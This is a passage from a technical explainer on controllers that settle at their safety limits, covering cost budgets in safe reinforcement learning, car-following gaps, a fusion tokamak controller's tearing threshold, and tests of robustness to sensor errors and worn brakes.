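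The boundary theorem concerns only the budget. A hard limit corresponds to a budget of zero, and a car that always keeps 60 metres satisfies it just as well as one that always keeps 30. The prediction that the car will settle at 30 comes from the value of a metre, not from the theorem. A designer with a budgeted controller needs both calculations, because the policy may spend most of its time at exactly 30 metres and use the budget for occasionally falling below it.

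The definition of cost also affects how serious the shortfalls are. If the cost counts only the time spent under 30 metres, a gap of 12 metres adds no more cost than a gap of 29, so a controller that earns more reward for closeness gains by going far below the limit whenever it breaks it. In CRAX, breaking a speed limit adds a fixed cost per step by default, whereas the cost of breaking a height limit grows with the excess.

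Policies that use a budget of 5 exactly can still differ widely from trip to trip, as these four do over 100 trips.

| Cost of each trip | Average | Trips over budget | Average of the worst ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on every trip | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 on 80 trips, 1 on 20 | 5 | 80 | 6 |
| 9 on 50 trips, 1 on 50 | 5 | 50 | 9 |
| 50 on 10 trips, 0 on 90 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The policy in the last row tailgates for five seconds on every tenth trip. This is the worst case by that measure, because costs can't be negative and so the worst tenth of trips can average at most ten times the overall average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found a trained policy at about that extreme. The task, PointPush1 in the Safety-Gymnasium collection of simulated tasks, has a cost budget of 25 per episode. The average cost was 20, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 204,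 so practically all of the cost fell in those episodes. The policy also earned almost no reward, so it wasn't doing the task well even in its safe episodes.

The occupancy measure cannot show this pattern because it determines the average cost but not how cost is distributed across episodes. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) points out that, unlike expected cost, the probability of exceeding a budget is not linear in the occupancy measure. Limiting that probability requires a separate constraint.

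Averages can hide two other kinds of offsetting. Pandit and colleagues study a supervisor that chooses a controller for each episode after seeing conditions such as a drone's payload or a weather forecast. If the budget applies to the average over conditions, the best policy may exceed it in some conditions and compensate in others. A car, for example, could have too many shortfalls in rain and fewer on dry roads. Many learning methods also let slack in some rounds of learning cancel violations in others. Pandit and colleagues count only the excesses, and in simulations of a drone and a building, their method had six to nine times less violation than methods that allow cancelling. They also give a version that must meet the budget in every condition.

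### When the controller stays inside the limit

The pattern does not arise if the limit is not binding, meaning that the best policy would respect it anyway. To check this, a designer can train a controller with no limit and measure its cost. Tomilin and colleagues did so with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs. On the easiest version of Humanoid Height, in which a simulated person has to move forward under a low ceiling, PPO's average cost was 20.2 against a budget of 25, so they concluded that the budget was not binding there.

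That check depends on how good the controller trained without a limit is. When Tomilin and colleagues trained a different algorithm, SAC, on the same task without a limit, its cost exceeded 25. A weak algorithm may stay within a limit only because it has not found the more rewarding behaviour beyond it. A designer should therefore try more than one algorithm before concluding that a limit is inactive, and repeat the check when a stronger one becomes available.

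Competing aims such as comfort or energy use keep a controller strictly inside the limit only when they outweigh the gain at the limit, as in the last row of the comfort table. A drop in fuel prices or a bonus for punctuality can change that balance and shrink a 40-metre gap to 30 metres, even if the safety rule stays the same.

Training can also end before the policy has used the budget. On harder versions of a walking task, Tomilin and colleagues found that direct training gave overly cautious policies, and that starting from a policy trained without limits made better use of the budget. Sometimes a policy's cost is low because it performs the task badly. One method averaged a cost of 1.6 on a task for a six-legged robot, but its reward was 0.4, compared with about 16 for the better methods. More training or a better algorithm may remove this kind of slack, so it is not a safety margin.

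A policy saved partway through training may be over or under its cost budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes how the cost oscillates around the budget and overshoots it in a common family of methods that adjust the multiplier during training.

### What trained controllers do

Fan and colleagues designed a learning algorithm to reach the boundary. One part of each update raises the reward while leaving the expected cost unchanged, to a first approximation. The other part moves the cost towards the budget, lowering it if the policy is over budget and raising it if the policy is under budget.

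They tested the algorithm on SafetyPointGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simple simulated robot travels to goals among hazards. They compared it with CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the policy is within the budget, and ESPO, which weighs the directions of improvement for reward and cost against each other. The new algorithm earned the most reward and kept its cost near the budget, while the other two settled well below it.

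This experiment is weak evidence about where trained controllers end up. It covers one task and two comparison methods, and Fan and colleagues say it does not establish a general ranking. Their convergence proofs also assume exact gradients, but the program they tested estimates them from samples.

Results on similar tasks differ widely. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on the same Safety-Gymnasium task with a budget of 25. Three earned high rewards at average costs of 47 to 52, about twice the budget. CPO averaged a cost of 19 but earned little reward. In CRAX, which has its own version of the task with different hazards, CRPO finished at a cost of 24.8 against a budget of 25, whereas Fan and colleagues had found it well below the limit.

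The strongest evidence that learned controllers keep their costs close to the budget comes from a larger set of runs in CRAX. Tomilin and colleagues trained four methods on that navigation task while varying the learning rate, the discount factor and other general settings one at a time. Average costs were between 23.3 and 25.5 in every configuration, although the methods handle the budget differently. PPO, which ignores the cost, reached a cost of about 100 on the same task. Where the limit is active and the task is easy enough to learn, a designer should therefore expect the trained policy to use nearly all of the budget.

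### Is unused budget lost reward?

Fan and colleagues treat the distance between a policy's cost and its budget as a measure of how well the method performs, with smaller distances better. Their argument has a precise local form. Let g_r and g_c be the gradients of reward and cost, the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise each of them fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, a policy with unused budget can convert some of it into reward at a rate of

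(g_r · g_c) ÷ |g_c|²

points per unit of cost. If 3 units are unused and the rate is 0.5, spending half of them gains about 0.75 points. The calculation holds only for small steps, and only when raising the cost in this way also raises the reward.

Tomilin and colleagues' results on a harder version of the navigation task, again with a budget of 25, show why the unused budget alone is a poor measure of lost reward.

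| Method | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 7.3 | 16.7 |
| CRPO | 26.1 | 18.9 |
| P3O | 23.4 | 64.1 |
| FOCOPS | 24.6 | 73.3 |

PPOLag left most of its budget unused and earned nearly as much reward as CRPO, which slightly exceeded the budget. The three methods close to the budget differ almost fourfold in reward. Most of PPOLag's shortfall against FOCOPS must therefore come from something other than caution, such as how well each method learned to find the goals.

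An algorithm that seeds the boundary can also do harm when the limit is inactive. The part of Fan and colleagues' update that raises a cautious policy's cost depends only on the unused budget, not on whether using it increases reward. Their proof that the cost converges to the budget does not require an active constraint either. If the best policy has a cost of 15 and the budget is 25, the idealized algorithm would add 10 units of violation and lose reward. Anyone who uses this kind of algorithm should first establish that the limit is active.

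Even when the limit is active, unused budget is wasted only if the threshold already includes every margin the system needs. The 30-metre gap includes no allowance for sensor error, so a car that keeps exactly 30 metres breaks the rule whenever its sensor overestimates the gap. Keeping 35 metres would protect against a car ahead that brakes at up to about 9.2 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, but would reduce the lane's capacity by about 320 cars an hour, or one eighth. The objective includes the lost capacity but not the added protection, so the extra five metres only lower the score.

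If the people who set the threshold already allowed for sensor error, hard-braking leaders and worn tyres, Fan and colleagues are right, and further slack duplicates that protection. The designer can tell only by finding out how the threshold was set. When the limit is a budget, it helps to calculate the total it allows. A fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day with a budget of half a second per trip may spend 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, below the minimum gap every day. An approver who expected the cars to stay well under that total has approved the wrong budget, because a well-trained controller is likely to use all of it.

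## Finding out whether a controller rides its limit

Calculations on paper are reliable only if the designer has written down every reward and limit that affects the controller, and an approver often receives a finished controller without its objective. Logs show how much time the controller spends near its threshold. Simulations with a different threshold show whether it stays there because of the threshold.

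### Measuring the slack

An analyst can select periods of steady following, calculate the slack as for human drivers, and plot its distribution. A plot of the gap itself can mislead, because the RSS minimum changes with speed. A car that always keeps exactly the minimum has widely spread gaps even though its slack is always zero.

The next step is to calculate the share of time in which the slack is in a narrow band just above zero. The band should be at least as wide as the sensor's error, which is 1.5 metres for a 5% error at 30 metres. The time below zero should be a separate figure, so that the two aren't added together.

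An evaluator can compare the controller's slack with that of human drivers. In the distribution that Zhu and colleagues fitted to traffic on Interstate 80, about 4% of headways correspond to a slack between 0 and 1.5 metres at 25 m/s. A controller that spends 80% of its time in that band is there about twenty times as often. If no human data exist, an evaluator can compare the band with its neighbours. In the Interstate 80 distribution, the next 1.5 metres also contain about 4%, because human habits vary smoothly across the threshold. If a controller spends 80% of its time in the first band and 5% in the second, the threshold probably explains the difference.

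Planning controllers offer more direct evidence because their optimization software usually calculates a multiplier for every constraint at every step. A positive multiplier means that the constraint is active at that step, so logging the multipliers also shows which of several limits is restricting the controller.

If the limit is a cost budget, you can compare it with the average cost over many trips and also plot the slack in the gap.

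### Moving the threshold

A spike near zero slack shows that the controller operates close to its limit, but the limit may not be the cause. Researchers can test this by changing the threshold in simulation and checking whether the controller's operating point moves with it.

1. Add or subtract a constant, such as 5 metres, from the minimum gap at every speed. Changing the leader's assumed braking instead would move the threshold by different amounts at different speeds.

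2. Keep the objective, the simulated traffic and all other limits the same. A planning controller only needs the new number. A learned policy needs retraining, unless its designers trained it on many thresholds and made the threshold one of its inputs.

3. Train a learned policy at least three times for each threshold, with different random seeds, because training runs with identical settings can produce different policies.

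4. Divide the change in the median gap by the change in the threshold. A ratio near 1 means that the number is setting the behaviour, and a ratio near 0 means that something else is.

Variation between training runs limits how precisely the ratio can be measured. If the median gap has a standard deviation of 1 metre across runs, then an experiment with three runs per threshold and a shift of 5 metres gives a standard error of about 0.16 for the ratio. That is small enough to distinguish a ratio of 1 from 0, but not from 0.8.

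The direction of the shift matters too. In the comfort example from the previous section, where the score is −g − C ÷ g, the best gaps for different thresholds are as follows.

| Minimum gap | Best gap, comfort weight 400 | Best gap, comfort weight 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 25 m | 40 m |
| 30 m (the actual rule) | 30 m | 40 m |
| 35 m | 35 m | 40 m |
| 45 m | 45 m | 45 m |

The first controller follows the threshold at every value, while the second follows it only above 40 metres. Raising the threshold far enough will push any controller that complies with the limit onto it, so lowering the threshold is a more informative test. This test belongs only in simulation, because a controller that rides its limit will then drive closer than the rule allows.

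| Share of time near the threshold | Response to a lower threshold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gap shrinks one for one | The controller rides the limit |
| High | Gap stays the same | Traffic, comfort or another limit holds it there |
| Low | Gap shrinks one for one | The controller adds a fixed margin to the threshold |
| Low | Gap stays the same | Another aim sets the gap, and the margin depends on that aim |

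An approver who can't retrain the controller can look for places in the logs where the threshold changed and little else did. A software update that changes the minimum gap is ideal. For speed, a straight stretch of road where the posted limit drops from 70 to 60 mph works too. Comparing gaps in fast and slow driving doesn't work, because people also leave larger gaps at higher speeds.

### Small slack with another cause

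Dense traffic is the most common cause of false alarms. Suppose a controller would keep a 45-metre gap on its own, but other drivers keep moving into the gap and reducing it to 31 metres. Its slack is one metre for much of the journey, the same as for a controller that rides the limit.

Results in *SECRM-2D* (Shi, Smirnov and colleagues, 2024) suggest that heavy traffic can largely override a controller's design. The researchers tested four controllers, including one with no learned parts that models realistic driving, on a simulated loop of road. The controllers' average speeds ranged from 27.5 to 32.5 m/s with 25 other cars on the loop, but only from 25.6 to 26.6 m/s with 50. Shi and colleagues attribute the similarity to the lack of room to manoeuvre. It would therefore be hard to tell from a log of the crowded loop which of the four controllers was the most aggressive.

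Three checks show whether a controller follows closely by choice or because traffic forces it to. The first is to repeat the analysis with light traffic only, where a controller that normally keeps a 45-metre gap has room to do so. The second is to track the gap after each cut-in. A controller that keeps a margin widens the gap beyond the 30-metre minimum, while one that rides the limit stops widening it at 30 metres. The third is to compare the controller with human drivers on the same road at the same hour, since an average over all traffic would make people look more cautious than they are in a queue.

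Raising the threshold doesn't show whether a controller rides its limit. A controller that traffic has squeezed to a gap of 31 metres has to widen that gap if the minimum becomes 35, even if it doesn't ride its limit. If the minimum is lowered to 25 metres instead, its gap stays roughly the same.

The way data is recorded can also create a spike. If a shield corrects the controller's commands, a log of the car's movements shows only the corrected result, even though the controller may have commanded a much closer approach. The log should therefore contain both the proposed and the executed action. A display or database that rounds negative slack up to zero also creates a spike and hides violations in it.

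### A fusion controller with three thresholds

An experiment in nuclear fusion comes close to a threshold test on a real machine. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device for fusing hydrogen. Its magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power but can set off a tearing instability, in which magnetic field lines break and reconnect. The plasma then loses energy and may collapse, which is called a disruption.

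Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. It adjusts the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and the shape of the plasma's cross-section. The training environment was a neural network fitted to earlier experiments. Given the state of the plasma and the controller's action, this network predicts the pressure 25 milliseconds later, along with a "tearability" between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a tearing instability is. With β for the normalized pressure, T for the tearability and k for the threshold, the reward is

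R = β if T < k,

R = k − T otherwise.

At a pressure of 2, a typical value in these experiments, the reward falls from 2 to about zero when the tearability reaches the threshold k. Below k, a tearability of 0.1 gets no more reward than one of 0.49, so the controller has no incentive to stay far below the threshold. If raising the pressure also raises the tearability, the best policy is to raise the pressure until the tearability is just under k.

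Seo and colleagues trained controllers with three values of k and tried each in one discharge, a run of the machine that lasts several seconds.

| Threshold k | Estimated tearability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Below 0.2 until 5 s | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
| 0.5 | Just below 0.5 to the end | Stable to the planned end |
| 0.7 | Around 0.7 after 3.5 s, with no later decrease | Stable to the planned end |

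The controllers brought the tearability to the values of k that the designers had chosen for the reward, 0.5 and 0.7. Nothing about the physics of the plasma singles out those values. Anyone who had seen only the discharge with k = 0.5 might have concluded that 0.5 was a natural operating point for this machine.

Seo and colleagues also ran a check that needs no retraining. They gave 1,000 random samples from the database of past experiments to the controller with k = 0.5 and predicted how the plasma would respond. When the tearability was above 0.5, the controller's action lowered it in 98.6% of cases, and when it was below 0.5, the action raised the pressure in 90.7% of cases, so the controller's priorities reversed at the threshold. A car designer can run the same check by giving a policy recorded situations with gaps of 25 to 35 metres and finding the gap at which it switches from closing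 in to backing off.

The tearability estimates come from the prediction model that served as the training environment, not from an independent instrument, so they show only that the controller met its threshold according to that model. They are also sensitive to measurement errors. A 10% error in the measured electron density changes the tearability by about 20%, which at 0.5 would be 0.1, or half the distance between the two higher thresholds. The evidence on whether the plasma survived is firmer, but there is only one discharge at each threshold. Seo and colleagues argue that a discharge counts for more than usual here because it contains many control cycles. This is a fair argument about tracking the threshold, which the controller has to do repeatedly, but it doesn't apply to survival, which each discharge tests once.

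### How the strictest threshold failed

The controller with k = 0.2 stayed much further from the predicted instability than the other two, and it was the only one to lose the plasma. The prediction model, applied afterwards, gave a warning 300 milliseconds ahead. The controller responded by calling for less beam power, but the power was already at its lower bound.

Operators had set that lower bound on beam power to keep the plasma from dropping into a state that holds its heat less well. The training environment did not include the bound, so the controller had learned to act as if it could always cut the power. With k = 0.2, it called for low power so often that it frequently hit the bound. A log of tearability alone would have made the controller look cautious for the first five seconds, even though it had no room left to cut beam power.

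Tightening a threshold can move a system from one limit to another. A car with a minimum gap of 60 metres instead of 30 would have to slow down after every cut-in, and in heavy traffic it might reach a minimum speed that another part of the software enforces. The analysis of slack therefore has to cover every limit on the controller, including limits on its own commands, and the threshold test has to record all of them each time the threshold changes.

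One discharge can't prove that the lower bound caused the failure. Seo and colleagues note that low pressure can also destabilize the plasma under some conditions, so the cautious policy may have helped create the instability that it then couldn't escape. Repeating the experiment with the same threshold and a reduced lower bound on power, or with a controller trained with the bound in place, would help separate the two explanations.

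### Later fusion controllers

The later DIII-D experiments used a different kind of controller, so their discharges can't be added to the comparison of thresholds. *Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein et al., 2025) describes a session of 11 discharges with a new prediction model. When the predicted risk rose, the controller redirected microwave heating to the layer of plasma where the instability forms. The paper reports that the controller avoided the instability in three discharges under conditions that had previously been unstable. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) covers the same session and identifies a weak tearing mode late in one of those three discharges, just before the planned reduction in power.

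The prediction model was right in nine of the 11 discharges. It missed the instability in the other two, which ran at a lower plasma current and became unstable because of a different disturbance. The slack between a predicted quantity and its limit is only as reliable as the prediction, so a log of predicted risk should come with an independent record of what happened.

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) explains the rule behind that controller. When the predicted probability of tearing passes 10%, the first microwave source switches from its normal task to suppressing the instability, and at 20% the second one does too. The rule doesn't reward pressure, so nothing in it would draw the plasma towards the 10% threshold. The software also restricts every command to a fixed range before sending it on. A learned controller running in this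 software could fail the same way as the one with k = 0.2 unless it was trained with those ranges.

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, from November 2026, describes a controller trained from the start in a simulation that limits each setting's range and how much it can change per half-second step. The controller's inputs include the settings it has already reached, so it can learn what to do when a setting has reached the end of its range.

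A simulated controller for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, stayed well inside its limits. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained it to bring a plasma to a target current, density and shape. The reward combines several terms that measure closeness to those targets with one that measures how far each magnetic coil is from its maximum current. Whichever term is currently worst gets most of the weight, so the controller gains little by giving up coil margin to track the targets better. In the three test runs they describe in detail, the highest coil current was between 10.4 and 11.1 kiloamperes, which is 11 to 17% below the rating of 12.5.

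The low share of time near the limit doesn't establish that the margin term is responsible. The task doesn't reward high coil current as such, so the targets in these three runs may have required no more than 11 kiloamperes. Retraining with a rating of 11.5 kiloamperes would help distinguish the explanations. If the peak current fell by about one kiloampere, the controller would be keeping a margin relative to the rating, but if it stayed the same, the targets would be setting the current.

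### Car-following controllers that keep the shortest safe gap

The SECRM family of car-following controllers is designed to ride the limit. Shi and colleagues reward SECRM-2D for driving as close as possible to the highest speed at which it could still stop if the leader suddenly braked. They note that behind a slower car, this means keeping the shortest safe gap. A hard constraint prevents the controller from accelerating past that speed, and a second term in the reward penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

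The minimum gap resembles the RSS formula, without the assumption that the follower accelerates while reacting and with an extra distance e that must remain after both cars have stopped. When both cars travel at a constant speed v, it is

g = vρ + v² ÷ 2b − v² ÷ 2B + e,

where ρ is the reaction time and b and B are the braking rates of the follower and the leader. Shi and colleagues prove that a car that always drives at its highest safe speed can settle at exactly this gap, and that it returns there after a small disturbance. They then tested three trained SECRM-2D cars behind a leader at 25 m/s, with e set to 4 metres. All three settled at the distances that the formula predicts, so their slack was practically zero.

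The gap depends on the braking rates. With the controller's reaction time of 0.1 seconds, equal braking rates give a gap of 2.5 + 4 = 6.5 metres, or 0.26 seconds. That is shorter than the 11 metres at ordinary Michigan drivers' closest moments. With the braking rates of the running example, 6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader, the gap is 19.5 metres. The formula also predicts that raising e by one metre in a threshold test will lengthen the gap by exactly one metre.

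The jerk penalty makes the cars approach the limit more smoothly but doesn't change where they settle. In steady following, acceleration stays at zero, so jerk is zero whether the gap is 6 metres or 60.

An approver can recognize a controller that rides its limit by how its slack shrinks after a disturbance, even in logs with few long periods of steady following. In the running example, each extra metre of gap raises the highest safe speed by about 0.24 m/s, so a car that drives at that speed closes roughly a quarter of its remaining slack every second. Its slack halves about every three seconds and tends to zero. With a 5-metre margin, the slack would level off at 5 metres instead.

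Shi and colleagues also varied the reaction time in an overtaking test. When they raised it from 0.1 to 1 second for all vehicles, which lengthens the required gaps, the controller's average speed fell from 21.3 to 19.2 m/s. This drop is consistent with the limit governing the controller's behaviour, although speed is a less direct measure than the gap.

In a simulated emergency on a motorway near Toronto, SECRM-2D never crashed, while four other controllers crashed in 6 to 24% of runs. The lead vehicles braked at no more than 3 m/s², and Shi and colleagues credit the result to accurate estimates of other vehicles' reaction times and braking. One of the other four controllers calculates its highest safe speed the same way as SECRM-2D but still crashed in 12% of runs, so the gap formula alone can't explain the difference.

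### Why time to collision can hide a short gap

Many learned driving controllers measure safety by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which the follower is closing in. It is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed. Shi and colleagues object that a threshold on this quantity can't guarantee safety in the worst case and that designers choose its value ad hoc. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Reinforcement-Learning-Based Car-Following for AVs* (2024), an earlier paper on the first controller in the family, reports that a typical controller with such a threshold could crash in simulation during and after training.

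Suppose a car follows 5 metres behind its leader, both at 25 m/s. The time to collision is infinite, so the car satisfies any threshold. Now the leader brakes at 8 m/s². After the follower's half-second reaction time, the gap is 4 metres, the follower is closing at 4 m/s, and the time to collision is one second. Even if the follower then brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the leader about 0.8 seconds later.

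A plot of slack in time to collision would have made this car look extremely cautious until the leader braked. An approver should therefore calculate slack twice, once for the quantity in the controller's own constraint and once for the quantity the safety rule is meant to protect. If a controller has ample slack in the first and none in the second, its constraint is badly chosen.

### Riding a speed limit

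SECRM-2D also has to observe a posted speed limit, and its reward treats that limit as a target. On an open road, the penalty is proportional to the difference between the car's speed and the limit, so driving 2 m/s below the limit is penalised as much as driving 2 m/s above it. With no other term that favours a lower speed, the steady speed with the highest reward is exactly the limit. The Highway Code warns human drivers against treating the limit as a target.

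In the test with 25 other cars, SECRM-2D had a limit of 34 m/s and averaged 32.45 m/s. The average doesn't show whether it kept a margin below its limit, because the other cars had a limit of 17 m/s and SECRM-2D may sometimes have had to wait behind one before overtaking. It would average 32.45 m/s if it drove steadily at 1.55 m/s (almost 5%) below its limit, but also if it drove at exactly 34 m/s for about 91% of the time and at 17 m/s for the rest. Plotting its speeds only for moments with a clear road ahead would distinguish a steady margin from riding the limit with interruptions.

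## Testing what happens when conditions differ from the model

A log can show that a controller settles at its limit, but not how much less safe the car is when a value used to set that limit is wrong. An evaluator can measure this by changing the conditions and counting violations.

### Weak brakes at 30 metres

Suppose the car in the running example keeps a gap of exactly 30.0 metres behind the leader, but its brakes are wet and deliver 5 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² that the formula assumes. Nothing else changes, and the leader brakes fully.

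1. During the half-second reaction time, the car covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s.

2. Braking from 26 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 26² ÷ 10 = 67.6 metres, so the car needs about 80.4 metres in all to stop.

3. The leader stops after 39.1 metres. The gap the car needed was therefore 80.4 − 39.1 = 41.3 metres.

4. From a gap of 30 metres, the car has 30.0 + 39.1 − 12.75 = 56.3 metres in which to brake. It reaches the leader's bumper at √(26² − 2 × 5 × 56.3), or about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

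A car with a two-second gap, or 50 metres, would have stopped with 8.7 metres to spare.

The impact speed is the square root of 2 × 5 × the missing distance, so the first missing metre adds the most speed. A car that is one metre short hits at 3.2 m/s, and one that is 11.3 metres short hits at 10.6 m/s. A car that drives exactly at the limit has no spare distance, so even a small shortfall causes a sharp rise in impact speed.

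| Follower's actual braking | Gap needed | Impact speed from 30 m | Impact speed from 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 m/s² (as assumed) | 30.0 m | None | None |
| 5.5 m/s² | 35.1 m | 7.5 m/s | None |
| 5.0 m/s² | 41.3 m | 10.6 m/s | None |
| 4.5 m/s² | 48.8 m | 13.0 m/s | None |
| 4.0 m/s² | 58.2 m | 15.0 m/s | 8.1 m/s |

Everyday driving would not reveal the problem. Even with the weakened brakes, a 30-metre gap is enough as long as the leader brakes at no more than 6.2 m/s², and ordinary hard braking in the Michigan data was around 2.8 m/s². The car could travel a long way without incident before its first full emergency stop.

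### Slopes, surfaces and worn parts

Wet brakes are one item on a long list. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined which physical conditions can make the values in the RSS formula wrong. Tyres can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the force pressing them onto it, where μ is the coefficient of friction. A slope reduces the pressing force slightly, and on the way down gravity also works against the brakes. With g for gravity and θ for the angle of the slope, the greatest possible braking is

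g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

If grip limits the follower's braking to 6 m/s² on level road, a 10% descent reduces it to 5.0 m/s², the same loss as the wet brakes. When both cars are on the slope, the leader's braking also falls, from 8 to 7.0 m/s², and the gap needed is 35.7 metres. If the leader has already reached level road, the gap needed is 41.3 metres. Slope data for the follower's position alone would not distinguish the two cases.

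Curves also reduce braking, because a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left to slow it. Koopman and colleagues list overheated or worn brakes, cold tyres and shallow tread among the factors that can weaken the follower's braking, while better tyres or upgraded brakes can make the leader stop faster than expected. Grip can differ even between two cars on the same stretch of road. After snow, the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

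Allowing for the worst combination everywhere is impractical. At 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate a minimum gap of more than half a kilometre for a follower on ice behind a leader on a good surface. They propose dividing a car's operating conditions into many small sets, such as "flat and dry" or "steep and possibly icy", each with its own assumed values and minimum gap. The car would switch between sets according to maps, weather and its own measurements, and might occasionally test its brakes. The proof of safety then holds within each set, leaving uncertain only whether the car has picked the right one. If the road is neither flat nor dry, a controller that settles on the limit for the "flat and dry" set is in the same position as the car with wet brakes.

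They also found a flaw in the formula, which compares only where the cars stop. If the follower has the better brakes, the cars can collide while both are still moving. For example, if both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the follower brakes at 8 m/s² while the leader manages only 4 m/s², the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, even though the follower closes in by 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect. The running example is not affected because its leader has the better brakes, but a car that updates the braking values as it drives could be.

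The paper analyzes mechanics and does not estimate how often any of these conditions occurs. It establishes which values to vary in a test, but the range has to come from fleet records.

### Small errors in what a learned controller observes

No formula predicts how a learned policy will respond to a wrong input, so researchers have to test it with wrong inputs. The most thorough early study is *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It used two kinds of simulated task, each with a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In both, the robot can earn more reward by breaking a safety limit. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for covering distance, and each step in which it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a side boundary counts as a violation. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for moving around a circle, but the permitted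 region is narrower than the circle, so following the full circle leads to violations.

The policies were trained with the method of Stooke and colleagues, which adjusts the multiplier during training, with a cost budget of 5 per episode. The researchers then altered the numbers that each policy received, but not the robot's real state. Each number could shift by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and the ant, in the simulator's units. Random errors came from a uniform distribution. For worst-case errors, a program searched at every step for either the shift that would lead to the most future cost or the one that would lead to the most future reward.

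Searching for high reward can be an effective way to attack a policy. The best policy within a cost budget already earns as much reward as any policy within that budget can, so an error that makes it earn more must push it over the budget. In the Car-Run task, average cost rose from 0.16 to 184 in an episode of 200 steps. Reward also rose 11%, from 561 to 625, so someone who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement. The result was almost the same whether the program maximized reward or cost.

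The table shows average costs. "Worst case" is the higher of the two search results, and the last two columns are for policies that Liu and colleagues trained under errors chosen to maximize cost.

| Task | No errors | Random errors | Worst case | Worst case after robust training | Normal reward lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.02 | 10% |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 13.5 | 24% |
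| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 5.3 | 12% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 9.0 | 40% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 56% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 9.0 | 35% |

Random errors pushed the cars' and drones' costs well over the budget of 5 but hardly affected the ants. Worst-case errors pushed every robot over the budget. For Car-Run, training under random errors lowered the policy's cost under random errors to 1.0 but left its cost under worst-case errors at 184. Training under worst-case errors brought that worst-case cost almost to zero and reduced the normal reward by a tenth. Car-Run was the most favourable case. On the other tasks, the same training reduced the reward by up to 56% and still left the worst-case cost above the budget.

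The worst-case column is relevant where someone could tamper with the sensors, and as a bound on the harm that errors of that size can do. It doesn't predict how a car would perform in ordinary traffic, where sensor errors aren't chosen to be as harmful as possible. The bound is also incomplete because the search can miss worse errors, as it did in the Ant-Run task. There, the search for high cost reached a cost of only 65.6, while the search for high reward reached a cost of 120.7.

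Random errors that change at every step are too mild a test, because they largely cancel out, whereas many real faults do not. If a miscalibrated radar always reads 1.5 metres too long, a car that relies on it to keep a 30-metre gap will follow at 28.5 metres for the whole journey.

### Was nearness to the limit the cause?

Liu and colleagues connect the fragility to a version of the boundary theorem, since a policy at the boundary exceeds its budget with any additional cost. That explanation doesn't fit the Car-Run policy, which had used 0.16 of its budget of 5. The car may still have been driving just below the speed limit, since its reward depends on distance covered, but the study does not report its speed.

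A policy can also be fragile because it reacts too sharply to small changes in its input. The paper's own mathematics gives this more weight than nearness. If an error of size ε affects one step, the expected cost rises by at most

2Lε(pC + γC ÷ (1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with its input, C is the highest cost of a single step, γ is the discount factor and p is the greatest chance of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Only p reflects nearness to the limit. With the value of γ in the experiments, 0.995, the second term in the brackets is 199C and the first is at most C. The bound therefore hardly changes whether the robot is next to the limit or far from it, while halving L halves it.

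The results for different kinds of training in Car-Run point the same way.

| Training | Normal reward | Cost with random errors | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 561 | 16.7 | 184 |
| With random errors | 557 | 1.0 | 184 |
| With a penalty for reacting to cost-maximizing errors | 552 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Directly under cost-maximizing errors | 506 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third policy earned almost as much reward as the first, so it probably drove nearly as fast, but its worst-case cost was 98% lower. In this task, a smoother policy provided most of the protection with little loss of speed. The penalty was unreliable in other tasks, and in Ant-Circle it produced a policy that earned almost no reward.

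The 10% drop in reward in the last row would make sense if the car had learned to stay further below the speed limit, so nearness to the limit may matter too. The study's training methods change both causes at once, so their effects can't be separated. A cleaner experiment would train policies with different speed limits and the same penalty on sharp reactions, apply identical errors to all of them, and count violations of the original limit.

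### Unexpected forces and noisy lidar

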